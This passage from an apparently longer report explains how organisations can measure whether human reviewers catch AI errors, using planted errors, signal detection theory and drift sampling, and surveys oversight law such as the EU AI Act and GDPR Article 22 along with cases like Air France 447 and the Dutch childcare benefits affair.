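|---|---|---|
| Switched when the machine was right (200 cases) | 120 | 100 |
| Switched when the machine was wrong (40 cases) | 16 | 36 |
| Switch fraction | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 10% |

Both doctors switched equally often, but B gave up nearly all the right answers that the machine contradicted.

The two scores also have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. In it, 100 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing verdicts from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was 30%, so people kept their own answer 70% of the time when it was wrong. They kept their first answer about equally often whether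 it was right or wrong, which suggests stubbornness more than good judgment.

Another 99 people also saw which words had influenced the AI. They kept 69% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones, so they were slightly better at telling when to switch, though the improvement was barely statistically significant.

Neither score covers cases where the reviewer and the machine initially made the same mistake, so the hospital needs to count those separately. Judging first changes how people work, so the hospital should measure d and f on cases where it did not ask for a first judgment.

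### Planting known errors

A good system makes too few errors to measure precisely how often reviewers catch them. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a hospital would have to determine the correct answer for 10,000 cases to collect 100 errors. Seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones, avoid the need to check so many cases.

Airports do something similar with threat image projection. While a security officer screens bags, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image, so the passenger's luggage still gets checked.

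Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software was set to add an item to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many insertions an officer must see before their score reflects skill more than luck. They measured this as reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers.

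About 100 insertions per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. They found that a standard formula predicts well how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

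If 100 insertions give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400. In the last six months of the study it would have taken 728, more than any officer saw. By then officers were finding so many of the items that their scores hardly differed. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images.

In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get real prohibited items past the officers. Officers with higher scores on the inserted images were more likely to find the real items. On average, though, officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images, some of which look artificial. The software also did not record false alarms properly, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score.

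The EDPS suggests similar insertions to keep overseers of automated decisions alert. But a false diagnosis attached to a real patient is far more dangerous than a picture of a gun in a suitcase. The patient may get the wrong treatment if the software fails to withdraw the false diagnosis or a colleague reads it first. Planting closed cases with known outcomes is safer, and works for X-rays or benefit claims that reviewers handle at a distance. Doctors at the bedside know who their patients are, so a separate simulation suits them better. A hospital that still wants to plant errors in live cases should exclude urgent patients and hold each decision until the doctor has seen the real output. It must also keep the false text out of medical records and any data used to train the system.

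Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones. Secret testing would probably damage their trust in management once they discovered it. However, reviewers who know about the tests may dismiss a real error as one of them. Buser and colleagues warn that an airport security officer may assume a bag is safe once the software reveals that it inserted nothing. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, which is unfair if the scores are based on only a few dozen images.

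The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, including omissions. A doctor's success at spotting misspelt drug names is weak evidence that she would notice if the system had ignored a nurse's note.

### Separating ability from caution

A reviewer can raise her detection rate simply by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues propose applying to oversight, separates a reviewer's tendency to reject outputs from her ability to recognise errors.

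In this theory, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output and rejects the output if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some right outputs seem more suspicious to her than some wrong ones. Her sensitivity, d′ (distinct from the detection rate, d), is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones, divided by the typical spread within each group. Her response bias, c, measures where she sets the threshold, and is positive if she is reluctant to reject outputs and negative if she rejects them readily.

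d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false alarm rate is the false override rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For a reviewer with 60% hits and 5% false alarms, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.90.

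| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about rejecting | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Quick to reject | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

The second reviewer corrects a third more errors than the first, but the two are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the second reviewer corrects ten more errors than the first but also wrongly changes 95 more right outputs. She is the better choice only if an uncorrected error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a wrong override.

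If missing a machine error is as bad as changing a right answer, both reviewers reject too many of the machine's answers. A reviewer with the same ability would do best with a c of about 1.55. She would catch only 27% of the machine's errors but change just 0.6% of its right answers, leaving about eight fewer wrong answers per 1,000 cases than the machine alone. The cautious reviewer in the table leaves about 17 more than the machine alone.

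A hospital can shift a doctor's threshold by telling her which mistakes matter most, but a low d′ means she needs better information, more time or more knowledge of the subject. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, which may not be true.

Without this separation, a change in how cautious people are can look like better judgment. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The explanations made them more willing to accept advice in general, but there was no clear sign that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

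*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction between losses from relying on an AI too much or too little overall and losses from relying on it in the wrong cases. It re-analysed an experiment in which some people saw heatmaps as explanations and others learned how accurate the AI was. The first kind of loss was similar in both groups, but people who knew the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to rely on it.

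### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target (in signal detection terms, c rises) and stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) hardly changes, and they usually raise fewer false alarms. This shift in behavior is partly sensible, since a suspicion is less likely to be correct when targets are rare, but it does harm when missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as with a blood clot or a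 bomb.

Feedback can make the effect stronger, because people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments that found the effect only when people received feedback. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers reversed the effect, but a hospital could hardly deceive its doctors this way.

Planted targets may help people notice rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones, and false alarms remained rare. In a second experiment, students searched for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended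 on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Planting misread doses might therefore make a doctor better at noticing misread doses but not missing evidence.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and this also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. The evidence that planted errors can measure detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve it.

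Because of the rare-target effect, a test in which half the outputs are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors doctors catch in normal work. If a system is wrong 0.5% of the time and the hospital plants errors in another 2% of cases, errors become five times as common, and doctors may catch a smaller share once the planting stops. But the rare-target experiments had people search pictures, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for people who review written arguments.

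### How many errors a test needs

For n planted errors, the margin of error around the detection rate is roughly

1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

With 100 planted errors and a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, it is about 5. A hospital that wants to show a new screen raised detection from 50% to 60% needs nearly 400 planted errors with each version of the screen.

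A doctor who catches all 60 planted errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of 5%. About one in twenty doctors with that miss rate would catch all 60 by chance.

Measuring the false override rate takes even more cases because small differences matter. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers correct half its errors, a false override rate of 2.6% cancels the gain. Measuring a rate that low to within one percentage point takes about 1,000 correct outputs.

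If the hospital plants errors in 2% of cases, a doctor who reviews 50 outputs a day encounters one planted error a day and needs about five months to encounter 100. A department of 20 such doctors encounters 100 in a week. The hospital can therefore measure how well the department catches errors much sooner than it can measure how well a particular doctor does. The planted errors also need to be varied, because 100 copies of the same mistake test only whether doctors notice that mistake.

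### Acting on the results and watching for drift

The hospital should decide before the test what it will do about each result, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterward. If doctors miss errors mainly at night, the hospital can change the staffing. If they miss one kind of error at all hours, the screen or the training is a more likely cause. If they change more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, the hospital can require a second opinion for overrides.

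*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists, which might cover whether overseers have heard of automation bias and have a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could tick every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Testing requires money and expertise, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. A reasonable compromise is a full test after each major update or change of staff, with a few planted errors between tests.

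Even excellent reviewers cannot see some failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Systemic oversight can reveal unequal treatment of groups and drift, a change in a system's performance over time. Most doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not notice even when the AI was rapidly getting worse, and real drift may be much slower.

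A hospital might check 200 randomly chosen outputs each month. If the system is normally wrong 5% of the time, the hospital should find about ten errors, and 20 or more would be very unlikely by chance. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would find at least 20 errors in slightly more than half of months, so it would probably notice the change within two months. A doctor who saw only ten of those cases each month would go from seeing, on average, one error every two months to one every month.

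But a serious problem in a small group can go unnoticed in the total. Suppose one patient in ten has both chest pain and a fever, and an update raises the error rate for these patients from 5% to 30%. The monthly sample would contain about 15 errors, too few to trigger the alarm, even though the group would have about six errors in 20 cases instead of one. The hospital should set a separate limit for each group in which errors are especially dangerous, and sample more of those patients. It then has to correct for the extra sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

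Outcomes can take weeks to arrive. A jump in pneumonia diagnoses or in disagreements with doctors' first judgments shows up sooner, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a winter outbreak. It should therefore lead to an early check, not an automatic shutdown.

The EDPS points out that reviewing a sample does not help people whose cases were not in it. When a group's count passes its limit, the hospital should review all of that group's recent cases and contact the patients who may need different treatment.

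## What the law requires of human oversight

The main laws on human oversight require organisations to appoint a person with certain powers, knowledge and support. None sets a minimum share of errors that this person must catch, and they mostly leave open how to prove that the person catches errors at all. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. European and British data protection law already restricts some decisions made with little real human involvement.

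### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and asylum decisions, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or welfare office.

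The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider could readily foresee that a busy doctor might approve a diagnosis without opening the record. Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

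Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table lists suggested tests for each ability, but the Act does not prescribe them.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Let its accuracy drop in a simulation and count who notices |
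| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Compare decisions made with and without wrong advice |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Ask what "92% confident" means for a given patient |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Time an override, and ask staff whether managers discourage it |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | Hold an unannounced drill |

A system can offer all these options and still get poor oversight. In the heart-sound experiment, all 48 participants were free to disregard the AI's label, as clause 4(d) requires, but only six mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

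Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe clause 4(b) is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is also not enough in law, because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. They say a provider should therefore have to check whether its measures worked.

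The clause could also lead providers to encourage too little reliance on the system. Because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, a provider may find it safest to fill the screen with doubts about the system's answers. If reviewers then reject correct answers, the harm would fall on the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring some human errors to giving machines more decision-making power.

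Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences. The recital allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

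Two people comparing the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistakes. The witness who picked out Robert Williams in Detroit may have repeated a mistake in this way. Requiring one of the two to look for other evidence, such as where the person was that day, would be a stronger check. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate, even though police can arrest somebody after a wrong match.

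### What the deployer must do

Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals and welfare offices. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace. For many uses, including welfare and hiring, deployers must also tell the people affected.

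"Support" could be the most useful word in the article. An official who has two minutes for a four-minute check lacks support in any ordinary sense, however well trained she is. An inspector could establish this from the number of cases and the staff rota, without testing anyone. However, the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an office might argue that it can decide its own staffing.

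The logs would help an inspector only if they record how the doctor checked a diagnosis, such as whether she opened the nurse's note, and not just when she approved it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. At one planted error a day, it would provide just enough data to estimate a doctor's detection rate once, with nothing to compare it with.

When police search recorded footage, Article 26 forbids them from basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the software's output. The rule's effect depends largely on what officers count as additional evidence, as it does with the American policy of treating a match as a lead.

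The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's article, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and lack of accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible to read the two articles together, so that "training" and "support" in Article 26 include measures against automation bias. No court has confirmed this reading. Fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

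### Dates, guidelines and technical standards

These duties were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The hospital's diagnostic system would probably fall under the later date, as a medical device.

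The rules will apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without meeting Article 14. For reasoning systems, whether the rules apply will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change.

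The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. This change may matter less for oversight than the delay, because general AI courses do little to stop people accepting wrong answers.

The European Commission has not yet explained to organisations what Articles 14 and 26 mean in practice. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the duties themselves are to follow. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that having a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for.

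Laux and Ruschemeier point to an exception that could undermine this. Providers can decide, without prior approval from any authority, that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and will not change it without "proper human review", which the exception does not define. If the person tends to accept whatever the system flags, the system has more influence than its classification reflects, but Article 14 does not apply to it.

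Technical standards should eventually give more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management.

A standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is in draft. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Other clauses cover overload, cases where a person cannot intervene in real time, and ways to keep the people who verify biometric matches independent of each other. DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. If the final text keeps the clause on testing and requires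 results from real users, providers will have a strong reason to measure users' awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 only requires them to enable.

Until then, organisations can use voluntary guidance. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, and an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is in draft. A provider that follows either one is not legally presumed to comply.

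### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

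European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that a decision can still be "solely" automated even if an employee clicks "approve". In their view, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Laux and Ruschemeier say that the required level of involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can rarely prove whether a person really made the decision.

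In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Had the Court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have used Article 22 against the agency, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

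This test depends on how much a score influences the decision, not just on who signs it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with a trained overseer who has full authority to override, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in a 2021 opinion, suggesting that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR.

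The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", and frequent agreement between lender and score is poor evidence of strong influence, because a careful lender would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. A lender could measure the influence by hiding the score in a random sample of applications, though no court requires this. In Dane County, showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by less than six percentage points, which suggests that they did not draw on it strongly. If hiding a credit score cut agreement from 98% to 70%, the lender would find it much harder to argue that its staff made the decisions.

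In February 2025, the Court ruled in a later case, against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, a court or authority must weigh its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation. Such an explanation makes it easier to contest a decision, because someone who learns that an old address lowered her score can correct the address.

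Article 22 may change. The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package, dated 19 November 2025 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), also proposed amendments to the GDPR. One would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would allow companies to fully automate more decisions, but it might also reduce the incentive to employ people who only click "approve".

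Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The rules, which took effect in February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

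A British welfare office can therefore automate a decision openly and assign its staff to appeals, where the family may bring evidence that the machine lacked. If the office claims that officials are meaningfully involved in every case, it should be able to show that they have the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

### American rules and military policy

Congress has passed no general law on human oversight of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such a system before using it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in some circumstances.

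California has more specific rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses must meet new duties when they use technology to replace or largely replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The duties do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power, but the rules set no minimum time per case. Another Californian law, in force since 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide.

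Military policy is vaguer. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must be tested realistically, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not require a person to approve every target. A missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react can therefore comply, provided that people have set suitable limits beforehand.

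In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only nuclear weapons, so it doesn't limit how quickly analysts may approve conventional targets that an AI system proposes.

### Whether the rules protect people or legitimise bad systems

Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasize officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green objects that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will supposedly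 correct its errors, and when the algorithm fails, the vendor and the policymakers can blame the official.

Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review its case. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, similarly argued for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm. The Commission's first draft of 2021 already mentioned automation bias, so Walter overstated the problem in complaining that the Act gave no consideration to human error. Still, a duty to keep people aware of a bias is much weaker than a duty to prove that they overcome it.

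*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers prevent discrimination, one of the main purposes of Article 14. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group had no AI. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

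The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not filter out the generic AI's discrimination. They followed the advice in about 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. These two results explain why the EU Policy Lab, the Commission's in-house research group, first reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI (2024) and later stressed that they followed both kinds equally (2025). The problem was more that they treated good and bad advice alike than that they obeyed blindly. The professionals also had their own biases: both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias.

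The researchers had warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. This is close to the awareness that Article 14 asks for, but it was not enough to prevent discrimination. However, nobody had told the professionals to prevent it, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed in a task. Following the generic AI could earn them more, because it predicted performance better than the fair one (about 92% accuracy, against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment shows that appointing an overseer does not by itself prevent discrimination. Overseers with clear instructions and a reason to follow them might do better.

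Enforcement is another weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that no one can prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, for example by looking for approvals that came too quickly.

The right answer may also be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider calls its hiring system fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it fails the test at 75%. Picking one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%, so an overseer could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so an overseer who follows the provider's figure could still break the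 law.

There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Without them, many organisations would give their staff no power to override AI at all, rather than replace poor oversight with something better. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could go against faulty scores because they had other information and the authority to use it, and Articles 14 and 26 require conditions of this kind. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. Green's charge of false security therefore applies better to a law whose main safeguard is a person's presence.

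Full proof that oversight works would also be hard to obtain before adoption. A small welfare office might not see enough errors, even over several years, to measure what share of them its staff catch. A test before launch would miss the complacency that develops after months of good results. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing every arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost for all high-risk systems. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements become stricter as the evidence improves.

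The cost of testing is a weaker objection for a provider that sells the same system to 200 offices. The provider could run one large test with realistic workloads and publish the detection and false override rates. Each office could then plant a few errors to check that its own staff do about as well. A regulator could require such tests only for systems whose errors are hard to reverse, such as those that help decide whether someone goes to prison. For decisions that people can easily appeal, it could accept the kind of checklist that Langer and colleagues describe.

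## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

A published detection rate would also affect who deserves the blame when an error gets through. If a hospital knows that its doctors catch half of the system's errors, it has accepted that the other half will reach patients. But if the man with the swollen calf dies, his record will show one doctor's name under "pneumonia", and an inquiry will probably start with her.

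### How blame reaches the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and the computers stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

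Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

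French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the feedback the pilots got from the system, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors because of icing, though not yet on this plane. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be considered at fault when the handover goes wrong.

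The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, but objects to treating their mistake as the whole explanation. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal went further and found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible". According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court said the companies should have dealt sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training. It convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that both companies, which a lower court had acquitted in 2023, said they would appeal. Blame can therefore move away from the human operator, although in this case it took 17 years.

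Criminal responsibility stayed with the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish points out that the car's built-in emergency braking, which Uber's software disabled, would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

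Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. Elish also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The technicians who ran it largely escaped blame, because they couldn't see the malfunction and investigators had traced the overdoses to the software by the time the press reported them. A doctor who approved a wrong diagnosis is easier to blame than those technicians, because anyone can later open the nurse's note and say the doctor should have read it.

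### Naming the reviewer's job

A hospital can't fairly judge a doctor's part in an error unless it has decided what she was there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers rarely decide this. Lawmakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The three law professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it overlook the problems that arise only when people and machines work together, such as sudden handovers.

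Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine jobs a person in the loop may have. The last column of the table lists suggested requirements for each job.

| Job | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt the output to unusual circumstances | Evidence the machine lacked, and time |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Regular practice |
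| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of how it came about |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Contact with that person |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Power to change the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Freedom from quotas |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Only to be there |
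| Interface | Help people use the system | Skill in explaining it |

One person often has several of these jobs, and the jobs can conflict. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis kindly to a frightened patient has less time to look for errors in it. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Elish and Tim Hwang call someone who answers for a decision without these a "liability sponge".

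A welfare fraud system in Michigan shows why an office should also say how well the job has to be done. When the system accused people without any human involvement, 93% of its accusations were wrong. With a human reviewer, 44% were. If both groups of cases were alike and the reviewers let every correct accusation through, then out of 1,000 accusations, 70 would be correct, and the reviewers would have stopped about 875 of the 930 wrong ones, or 94%. Nearly half of the people they accused would still have been innocent. The two groups of cases may well have differed, but the calculation shows that even an excellent reviewer can't make up for a system this inaccurate. The people who kept it running should answer for those accusations.

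A job title can suggest powers that a person doesn't have. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), an assessor of elderly people's care needs in Australia enters data into a program that calculates their support package, and she cannot override the result. Her title suggests that she can correct the program, but she can answer only for the data she enters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

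The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. It also reported that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for.

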